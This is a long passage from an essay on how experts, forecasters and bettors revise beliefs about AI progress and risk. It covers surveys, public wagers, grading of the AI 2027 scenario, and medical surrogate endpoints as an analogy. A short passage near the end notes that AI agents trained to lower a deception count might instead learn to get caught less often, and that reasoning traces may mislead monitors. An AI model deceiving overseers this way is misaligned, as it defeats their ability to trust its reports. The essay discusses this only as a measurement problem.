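The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, because the superforecasters changed their views more than the experts did. People hope near-term evidence will produce this kind of convergence. In 2025, the superforecasters most commonly expected AI to be a technology of the decade. By 2026, 43% of them thought it would most likely be a technology of the century. But the public's views hardly changed, so the gap between the public and the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

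Most participants (74%) changed their beliefs by one point or less. Another 15% raised them by more than a point and 11% lowered them by more than a point, even though everyone had lived through the same nine months. Some of those large changes may be real, and others may just be inconsistency, as in the studies of corrections.

The change was smaller at the top of the scale. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts in the first survey gave, on average, a 32% chance that AI would be at least a technology of the millennium. In the eighth wave, the average was 35%. The two averages may not cover exactly the same people, but they suggest that experts mainly came to think AI was less likely to be a disappointment.

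Superforecasters also now expect faster progress than experts on some questions. The panel forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the experts' was 2030. The panel also forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100. The medians were 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were more sceptical than experts on all four AI results in the first table. The members of the two projects were not all the same, so this shift may not reflect individual changes of mind.

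Even those dates may soon look too late. All three groups expected the best AI to manage tasks of three to four hours with the same reliability by the end of 2026, up from one and a half hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model managed tasks of three hours and six minutes.

Expecting AI to have a larger impact does not mean expecting it to be riskier. Superforecasters had raised their estimate of AI's importance the most, and they were also the most optimistic about it. In the same survey, about 70% of them thought AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

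The next two waves do not show whether the panel became more worried. Wave 9 asked about catastrophe under slow and rapid progress, but there are no earlier figures to compare the answers with. Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, asked about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected Americans to live to 95 on average by 2100 if progress was rapid, and to 85 if it was slow. The same experts had said that rapid progress would make a catastrophe several times as likely. News of faster progress could therefore raise both their fears and their hopes, which a question about overall impact cannot measure separately.

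### Two Millennium Prize problems

In August and September 2025, the panel also considered the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving another, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less, and another quarter gave 81% or more.

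On 8 September 2026, less than a year after that survey closed, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

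The experts who gave these events a low probability had different reasons, so they should now revise their beliefs by different amounts. Some thought that AI could only apply known techniques, or that solving such a problem would require a new kind of system. One wrote that current AI did not seem able to do this sort of creative mathematics "at all". These experts were wrong about AI itself, and if that view also made them doubt that AI could become dangerous, they have a reason to reconsider.

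Others thought an award by 2027 was almost impossible however good AI became, because the Clay institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before paying. They may still be right. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute requires mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it, and a computer check is not enough. That could take a while. Rubinstein released a 265-page draft guide two days after the proof appeared, but it still relied on the Lean code for the central inequality. An expert who gave 5% because of the waiting period has learned less about their mistakes than one who gave 5% because they thought the mathematics was too hard.

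Many of the optimists cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Observers later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. He was right about the problem and nearly right about the date, although a competitor solved it. Some sceptics had cited the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. Someone deciding which authorities to believe about the next decade can reasonably consider these predictions, but one good prediction and one bad one are a short record.

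Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration expected to learn very little about the risk of catastrophe from seeing AI solve new mathematical problems. Suppose, more generously, that someone shared the median LEAP expert's figures for catastrophe by 2100 (2% after slow progress, 10% after rapid) and thought the two scenarios equally likely. If they considered proofs like these by the end of 2026 eight times as likely in the rapid scenario, they should now be 89% sure of rapid progress, and their estimate of catastrophe should rise from 6% to about 9%. Even certainty of rapid progress would raise it only to 10%, so results about capability can move this person's estimate by at most four points.

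All ten of these waves came before the two proofs. The panel already has its members' forecasts and written reasons from 2025, so a new survey could compare the most surprised members with the least surprised. If the proofs changed minds about AI in general, experts who had given a 10% chance by 2040 should have moved further than those who had given 95%. The comparison would be imperfect because the two groups probably differ in other ways, including how readily they change their minds.

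### An hour at Harvard

A talk can apparently change people's estimates of AI risk more than months of AI progress changed the panel's view of AI's impact. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then answered objections from the moderator, Greg Kestin, for 35 minutes and audience questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what 89 audience members thought before and afterwards.

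The audience estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies continued largely without outside interference. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the talk's effect, because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median could move only from the middle of one range to the middle of another. A third of the audience chose a higher range, 7% chose a lower one, and 61% did not change their answer.

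The effect depended on how much people already knew:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Chose a higher range | Chose a lower range | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only two experts changed their answers, so the last row could easily be due to chance. But the rest of the pattern fits the 2022 tournament, where people who already knew the arguments barely changed their minds. It also fits the economic experiments, where less confident people gave more weight to new information. Before the event, people with different levels of familiarity gave similar estimates. Afterwards, the less familiar were more worried, so the talk created a disagreement between newcomers and experts.

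The audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing that AI might kill everyone, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Some may have given higher answers because they had just heard Soares, who also co-wrote the study, argue for them. Nobody asked the audience again later. If the change faded as fast as the one in the recession experiment, where about 40% remained after two weeks, the average would by then have been only two or three points above where it started.

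### Researchers and the public

Surveys of AI researchers cover a longer period. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The date by which researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar loss of human power was 5% in both surveys.

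The researchers thus brought their forecasts of AI forward by 13 years in a single year, while their median estimate of the risk stayed the same. This is the clearest sign in any of these surveys that beliefs about progress can change without beliefs about danger changing too. It is not conclusive, because the second survey drew on a wider range of conferences and so reached many different people. Estimates of the risk may also have changed in ways the median does not show. In 2023, as Kestin and Soares note, the average answer was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. That minority could have grown or shrunk without affecting the median.

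Polls of the public are harder to compare. In July 2023, 70% of American voters in a YouGov poll agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024, as did 96% of Soares's audience after the talk in 2026. These groups are so different that the figures clearly don't show a trend. But news reports often cover one poll at a time, without the information readers would need to notice such a difference.

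Poll results also depend on how the question is worded. Seventy per cent of voters call AI risk a global priority when a pollster suggests it, but fewer than 1% of Americans name technology when asked for the country's most important problem. Pollsters repeat the second question regularly, so its results can be compared over time. The share naming technology rose only slightly in 2025, from about 0.4% to 0.6%, and the public's answers also moved little on LEAP's ten-level scale. Both results suggest that most people's general view of AI changed little during a year of rapid AI progress.

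### Why the cause of a change is hard to find

None of these projects had a comparison group that missed the news. When LEAP's superforecasters raised their estimates between 2025 and 2026, AI had passed many tests, companies had released new models, and revenue had grown much faster than expected. Their colleagues had also changed their minds, and answering detailed questions about AI every month may itself have changed how the panel's members think. We cannot tell from the figures which of these mattered, or whether any single resolved question did.

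These results also don't show how beliefs would have changed if the news had been different. If the superforecasters would still have moved up by 0.39 points had the news in those nine months been disappointing, perhaps because they were gradually adopting the experts' views, we would have no reason to attribute the increase to the evidence.

The Harvard study is less exposed to the first problem, since little else can have happened to the audience in an hour, but the audience knew what the speaker hoped to hear. LEAP's questions cover many subjects and nobody is trying to persuade the panel, though many other things could have changed the panel's beliefs over nine months.

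Researchers could do better by planning around events with known dates, such as the mathematics olympiad, which takes place every July. They could randomly assign half of a panel to answer questions about AI risk in the week before the results and the other half in the week after. With enough people, a difference between the halves would mostly reflect that week's news, most likely the olympiad results. The researchers could ask both halves again in the autumn to see whose answers had changed since, but by then everyone would know the results, so there would be no comparison group.

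### Whether the best crux has been met

The 2023 study's best crux was whether METR or a similar group would find dangerous autonomous capabilities in leading models by the end of 2030. I consider the question still open in December 2026, though recent events point towards a yes.

One sign is that OpenAI raised its rating for autonomy, which covers a model's ability to avoid being shut down and to improve itself, to medium. But medium is only the second of four levels, and OpenAI rated its own models, whereas the crux requires a finding by an outside evaluator. The increase in its biological rating shows that a model can become more dangerous in one respect without meeting the criteria of a question about another.

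People may also change their minds before a question officially resolves. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that some LEAP members already took Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. If enough people revise their beliefs in response to such signs, a formal finding in 2028 or 2029 will appear to change few minds, because they will already have changed. CruxBench's comparison with market prices had the same problem.

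In 2023 the median sceptic gave such a finding a 1% chance, which now looks much too low. If a sceptic has since raised that chance to 30%, and would still put the risk of catastrophe at 1% if the question resolved yes and about 0.1% if it resolved no, they should already put the overall risk at nearly 0.4%. The institute could check this now by asking the eleven sceptics both questions again.

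## Public bets and what the losers concluded

People who bet in public are easier to track than members of a panel, because they agree on terms in writing and both sides often write about the result. Readers can see whether the loser conceded, and whether the concession covered only the question they bet on or also the larger dispute. But few people make such bets, and those who do probably care more than most about checking whether their predictions were right. The bets that become famous may also be atypical. We therefore can't infer from these bets how losing usually affects people, or how it affects onlookers, whom nobody surveyed.

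### Metals and temperatures

The biologist Paul Ehrlich thought that population growth would make raw materials scarce, and the economist Julian Simon thought that human ingenuity would make them cheaper. In 1980 they made a bet, for which Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and bought $200 of each on paper. If the metals cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay it. The world's population grew by about 800 million over the decade, but the prices fell, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

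Ehrlich paid, but he conceded nothing about population. He told the journalist John Tierney that the bet meant nothing, that the prices would rise eventually, and that he worried more about the planet's capacity to absorb the damage people do. He had a point about the metals. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski later found that Ehrlich would have won over most other ten-year periods since 1900. The population was growing throughout, so the prices in any one decade are weak evidence about whether growth causes scarcity, but his objection would have been more convincing if he had made it before he signed.

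The British climate scientist James Annan looked for bets with people who thought that scientists were exaggerating global warming. One was Richard Lindzen, an American atmospheric physicist who had said that the climate was as likely to cool as to warm over the next 20 years. Even odds would be fair to someone who believed that, but Lindzen wanted 50 to 1 in his favour, as Annan recounted on the climate blog RealClimate (2005). Those odds are roughly fair for someone who thinks cooling has a 2% chance, whereas Annan's own rough reading of the mainstream forecasts put the chance at about 10%. A careful bettor asks for better odds than he needs, but hardly that much better. The negotiation revealed more than the result of a bet could have, without a 20-year wait.

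Two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, did accept a bet. DeSmog's *A 12-Year-Old Bet on Global Warming Is About to Pay Out* (2017) reports that in 2005 the two sides staked $10,000 on whether 2012–2017 would be warmer than 1998–2003, as measured by US government data. The later period was clearly warmer. E&E News' *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost* reports that, according to Annan, the Russians refused to pay and Bashkirtsev wanted a new bet for $100,000. RealClimate (2021) reported that two years later they had still not paid or even answered emails.

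If Annan's account is right, Bashkirtsev had not given up his theory. Annan sees betting as a way to test whether people believe what they say, but it works only if they expect to pay if they lose, since someone who doesn't expect to pay can accept any odds.

RealClimate also describes a bet lost by Joe Romm, who was not a sceptic of global warming. He had expected the Arctic Ocean to become essentially free of summer ice sooner than it did. The winners, Annan, William Connolley and Brian Schmidt, were also still waiting for their money in 2021.

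The economist Chris Hope did collect his winnings. At a conference in Cambridge in 2011, he offered the audience, mostly climate sceptics, a £1,000 bet that 2015 would be hotter than 2008. Two members of the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a sceptical British think tank, accepted. Accounts of the terms differ. Vaidyanathan (2016), in *Betting on the climate to win cash*, writes that Hope needed 2015 not to be cooler than 2008, while DeSmog's *Climate Science Denier Feels 'A Bit Stupid' After Losing £1K Bet* (2016) says the sceptics bet that it would be more than 0.1°C cooler. Hope won under either version, because 2015 was 0.35°C warmer and was then the hottest year on record. He had shared some of the risk with Annan and, by his own account in dana1981 (2016), *A climate scientist and economist made big bucks betting on global warming*, made £1,334.

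One of the losers, the engineer Sir Alan Rudge, accepted that he had to pay and said he felt "a bit stupid" about the bet. DeSmog's *Two Members of Lord Lawson's Climate Denial Think Tank Lose £2K* (2016) quotes the foundation's director, Benny Peiser, as saying "You win some, you lose some" and that the pace of warming was nothing to be greatly concerned about. The losers had bet that the world would not warm, so the result could not have refuted Peiser's claim that it was warming too slowly to matter.

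A sceptic could also reasonably have treated one hot year as weak evidence, since 2015 had a strong El Niño, a natural cycle that temporarily warms the planet. Annan's bet compared six-year averages, which were a better proxy, but its losers conceded less than Rudge did.

### Olympiad gold and takeoff

Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) was a proxy for their dispute about whether AI would take off gradually or suddenly. They staked only their reputations. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, written in early 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in at least one of those contests.

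Unlike most bettors, Christiano wrote down beforehand how a loss would change his mind. If he lost, his probability of a sudden takeoff might rise from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. For his beliefs to be consistent, four years without a gold should have lowered his probability of a sudden takeoff only to about 28%. He also suggested that an observer who had trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano if an AI won gold, and Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky if none did. When a reader objected that neither man had spent long on the question, Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to change one's trust much less.

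Christiano thought the bet was a poor test of the larger dispute. It mostly tested his intuition about theorem proving, a field in which he had never worked and which had attracted little investment. On the gradual view, progress should be smooth in crowded, economically important fields, so a surprise in a neglected one hardly contradicts it. He wrote that many other questions would be more relevant, but that he and Yudkowsky could not find one they disagreed on.

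Yudkowsky and Christiano had tried to find a bet. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. They included ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, and the world economy doubling in four years before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and thought people would have to confront the dangers of AI before anyone spent $10 trillion on a model. He was willing to bet on growth, and put the chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045 at more than 25%. But Yudkowsky, betting against this, could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

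They also looked for something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could make a surprising prediction of his own. They found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". Their theories differ mainly about events too late to bet on, and the terms used to describe those theories may make the disagreement harder to pin down. Thomas Larsen, who also works on AI forecasts, argues in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* that "fast" and "slow" takeoff are unclear concepts that people in AI safety rely on too much.

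In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold threshold at the IMO with 35 points out of 42. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) notes that both systems solved five problems and failed on the sixth, the hardest. Yudkowsky's forecast of the medal was better than Christiano's, but Christiano was right to doubt that AI would solve the hardest problem. He had said in 2022 that a gold without the hardest problem would change his mind in the same direction as solving it, but less.

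A reader commenting on his post says that Christiano confirmed the result. Neither he nor Yudkowsky seems to have said publicly how it affected his views on takeoff. We know what Christiano expected to conclude from losing, but not whether he revised the 30%.

Observers disagreed about what the result meant. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* treats it as a big deal, mainly because OpenAI used a general language model instead of one built for mathematics. It adds that many people had already raised their estimates of transformative AI well above the 40% that Christiano had planned to adopt. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that AI systems could already solve problems of that difficulty, and that their failure on the hardest one rules out only extremely rapid progress.

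In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, azsantosk (2023) reports that his opponent, Michael Vassar, asked him how winning such a bet could change people's minds.

### Caplan's exams and the end of the world

Bryan Caplan, the economist who prepaid a bet on the end of the world, had a strong betting record before he bet on AI. The Guardian headlined a 2023 article about him *This economist won every bet he made on the future*. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan reported that ChatGPT had earned a D on his labour economics exam, and compared enthusiasm for AI to mass hysteria. He estimated that at least 95% of new technologies badly disappoint the people who promote them. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, bet him that by the end of January 2029 an AI would get A's on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterm exams.

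Within three months, it looked like Caplan might lose his bet. GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had done badly on and scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan greeted the result with "no small dismay" and wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, "When the answers change, I change ..." He first suspected that his blog post about the exam had been in the model's training data, but knowledgeable friends told him it hadn't.

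Caplan then gave GPT-4 a new exam, which it could not have seen. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that the model scored 74 out of 90, when 50 was enough for an A. A bettor can check a side assumption before blaming it for an unwelcome result. The new exam was an easy way to do this, and more useful than arguing about the assumption.

The bet required five A's, so two did not formally settle it. After grading the first exam himself, Barnett wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that he was still unsure whether 2023 models could earn enough A's for him to win. Today's models almost certainly could, so Caplan has effectively lost.

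Caplan's surprise changed what he thought AI could do in an exam, but there is no clear evidence that it changed his view of extinction risk. The best clue to his wider expectations is a later bet with Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who expects AI to make the world "extremely crazy". Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan pays $5,000 if, in any year up to 2044, the world economy is at least four times its 2024 size or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays $1,000. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost over every earlier 20-year period.

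Fourfold growth in 20 years averages about 7% a year. If we ignore interest and the changing value of money, Caplan should accept these odds only if he gives the two outcomes together less than a one-in-six chance. So even after GPT-4 earned A's, he was willing to bet heavily against AI transforming the economy by 2044. This fits his earlier scepticism, but he could also have taken the bet after becoming noticeably less sceptical. The terms also do not distinguish a boom from a disaster.

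Caplan's prepaid bet with Yudkowsky, due in 2030, is the only one of these wagers directly on the long-run question, but its result may change neither man's mind. Someone who gives AI a 90% chance of eventually ending the world, including a 20% chance before 2030, should lower the 90% only to 87.5% if the world survives until then. Yudkowsky could therefore pay in full and consistently remain almost as worried.

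### A bet that is still open

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks AI companies exaggerate what their systems can do, has a bet with Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. At the end of 2024 they listed ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Judging some of the tasks, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, will be quite subjective.

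Marcus already favours stricter regulation of AI, partly because he considers AI unreliable. If Brundage wins, Marcus will have been wrong about how capable AI would be by then, but that need not change his mind about whether governments should regulate it.

### Two days without a disagreement

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both appeared in April 2025 and came to represent opposite views of AI's future. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

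That July, members of both groups met at a workshop and spent two days looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found none. Carlini, who had brought them together, then drafted a joint statement, published in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

They agreed that AI might match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, and that it might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They all thought "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, would probably not arrive before 2029. But three of the *AI 2027* writers gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

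Higher test scores will not settle the argument, because the two sides disagree about what the scores mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI could beat every programmer on a test of fixing software and still be unable to replace programmers. The *AI 2027* group accepts that there is a gap between tests and real work but thinks it is smaller, and treats some tests as important evidence of how soon AI could automate AI research. The group expects such automation to cause an explosion of progress, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and slow adoption to hold progress back.

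Both sides also agreed that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs of autumn 2026 suggest that this was too cautious, although mathematicians took part in both. If AI does discover new science independently before early 2029, both sides will have been wrong, and the result will not favor either.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* recalls an earlier and more useful test. According to the commenter, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. People could easily disagree about whether a product fits that description.

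The two groups also agreed about policy. Both wanted independent audits of leading AI systems, protection for whistleblowers, a ban on letting current AI control critical systems on its own, and a government able to detect a secret burst of AI progress. They agreed on these policies without changing each other's minds about the long run, and a legislator might find that agreement more useful than the result of any bet.

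### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made many dated predictions, so its writers could compare it with events. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published that February, they estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Some of the comparisons were:

| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
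| Leading company's annualized revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over the nearest rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% figure depends on several choices. The writers averaged within categories first, because seven of their 15 measurable predictions were about computing power. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%. The length of coding tasks AI could manage grew either on schedule or a third too slowly, depending on how one treats an error in the graph they originally published. Most of the non-numerical predictions looked about right, though the writers admitted some had been easy.

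They graded the scenario again in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the pace at 70–90%. This does not necessarily mean AI had sped up, because they had dropped some old predictions, including those about test scores in mid-2025. The scenario's chapter on mid-2026 had also gone wrong. It predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and prioritize computing power, but the writers saw no sign of this.

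The largest numerical error was in the forecast of public attention to AI. The writers responded that AI did seem much more prominent than a year earlier, and wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure. They may be right, but they questioned the measure only after their forecast had missed, much as Ehrlich did with the metals.

The writers did change their forecasts, in both directions, but the changes concerned when powerful AI will arrive, not how dangerous it will be. Between April 2025 and the joint statement, their median dates for strong AGI became two to four years later. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the lead writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for a related milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write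 code. By August, he was slightly more confident in his forecasts because several methods of estimating the date had produced similar results.

A reader who treats 2027 as a deadline will also misjudge the scenario, because the arrival of 2028 without superintelligence will not by itself refute its writers. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 was the single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, another of the writers, said on AXRP's *50* (2026) that they had wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

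Their method also makes it easier to revise the scenario's speed than to reject its direction. They check whether events are roughly following the scenario, estimate how fast, and change the dates of later events accordingly. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept nearly every figure in the table and still deny that an intelligence explosion will follow.

A forecaster who overestimated the speed of AI progress may still have been more accurate than most. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much less progress than occurred, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd concluded that his own forecasts had also been too slow.

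In February, the *AI 2027* writers warned that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

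## How a proxy can mislead

People who lose a bet often say that it measured the wrong thing, as Ehrlich said of the metals in his bet. Sometimes they are right. Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades. They often can't wait to see which patients live longest, so they use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that takes the place of the outcome that matters. Researchers may need thousands of patients and many years to show that a drug prevents heart attacks, but they can show within weeks that it lowers blood pressure.

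### What a surrogate has to capture

In the 1980s, researchers often accepted a surrogate if it correlated well enough with the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a stricter rule, that a test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it changes the outcome. With Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome, such as death, the two main conditions in simplified form are:

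P(T given S and Z) = P(T given S)

P(T given S) ≠ P(T)

The first condition is that once doctors know a patient's surrogate measurement, learning which treatment the patient received doesn't improve their estimate of the chance of death. Suppose a cancer drug shrinks tumours but also damages the heart. Of two patients with equally small tumours, the one who took the drug is more likely to die, so tumour size fails the condition. The second condition is only that the surrogate is related to the chance of death.

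Researchers can rarely be sure that a surrogate meets the first condition. A checklist for planning trials, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

A surrogate that works for one kind of treatment can also fail for another. Prentice gives the example of blood pressure, which might stand in for heart disease when researchers compare blood pressure drugs, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. An AI proxy could fail in the same way. Reading models' written reasoning may let evaluators compare the honesty of two models trained by the same method, but it could be worthless for judging a model that was rewarded in training for reasoning that looked honest.

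A proxy can also mislead if its threshold is badly chosen. Prentice discusses a plan to judge breast cancer screening by counting advanced cancers instead of deaths. If the definition of "advanced" is too narrow, it leaves out some cancers that kill, and screening could prevent those deaths without changing the count. If it is too broad, it combines mild and severe cancers, and the screened women may have more of the mild ones. A question about "serious" AI accidents needs a similar threshold. Setting it at a billion dollars of damage excludes a case where an AI almost took over a power grid, while setting it at a million includes many ordinary software faults.

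### The drugs that stopped irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress those extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in the late 1980s. It first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, the surrogate for survival, and then randomly assigned the patient to the drug or a placebo.

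According to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991), 63 of the 755 patients who received encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 who received a placebo (3.5%). Most of the extra deaths came from disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The researchers stopped giving both drugs early.

Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) offer a likely explanation in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. Flecainide slows the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. In heart muscle that is short of blood, a slower signal can circle back on itself and start a dangerous rhythm.

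Karakasis and colleagues also think doctors applied the trial's results too broadly. Most of its patients had recently had a heart attack and many had weak hearts, but for more than three decades doctors have largely avoided flecainide in other kinds of heart disease as well. Newer studies suggest that some patients with stable disease may be able to take it safely, though Karakasis and colleagues don't consider this evidence strong enough to change practice. People could make the same mistake after a startling AI incident by applying what they learn from one system to systems that work quite differently.

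Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, call this kind of result a surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients in each group:

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with extra beats | 500 | 100 |
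| Their risk of death | 10% | 15% |
| Patients without extra beats | 500 | 900 |
| Their risk of death | 4% | 9% |
| Total deaths | 70 | 96 |

In both groups, people with extra beats are more likely to die, and the drug removes most of the extra beats. If the drug did nothing else, deaths would fall from 70 to 46. But it also adds five percentage points to everyone's risk of death, which outweighs the benefit. Checking Prentice's first condition would have revealed the problem, because patients without extra beats die more than twice as often if they take the drug.

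*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two reasons other than a harmful side effect that a surrogate can mislead. Something else may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. For instance, if damaged heart muscle causes both extra beats and death, suppressing the beats leaves the damage in place. Or a treatment may improve the surrogate in some patients and affect survival in different ones.

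A surrogate can therefore predict well which patients will die without reliably showing whether a treatment works, as *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains for cancer trials. Measures of AI risk can have the same problem. Suppose researchers count how often AI agents deceive their users. A high count may be a good reason to worry. But once companies train their agents to lower the count, it may fall because the agents deceive people less often, or because they have learned to get caught less often, which makes them more dangerous.

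Medical researchers can check for such problems because they have recorded both the surrogate and deaths in past trials. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, review methods for pooling many trials to test whether the treatments that improve a surrogate most also help patients most. Some methods measure what share of the uncertainty about the outcome the surrogate removes, which is the same idea as the percent of maximum for a forecasting question. Statisticians calculate that share from what happened to patients, but Rosenberg and colleagues had no past AI catastrophes to pool, so they had to rely on what forecasters said they would believe.

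### The slowdown in surface warming

Climate change is an intermediate case, because scientists have good measurements but have to wait decades for the outcome. A very strong El Niño made 1998 the hottest year on record at the time, and surface temperatures then rose slowly for more than a decade. In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the trend from 1998 to 2012 at 0.05°C per decade, less than half the 0.12°C per decade since 1951. Most climate models had predicted faster warming, and many sceptics said global warming had stopped.

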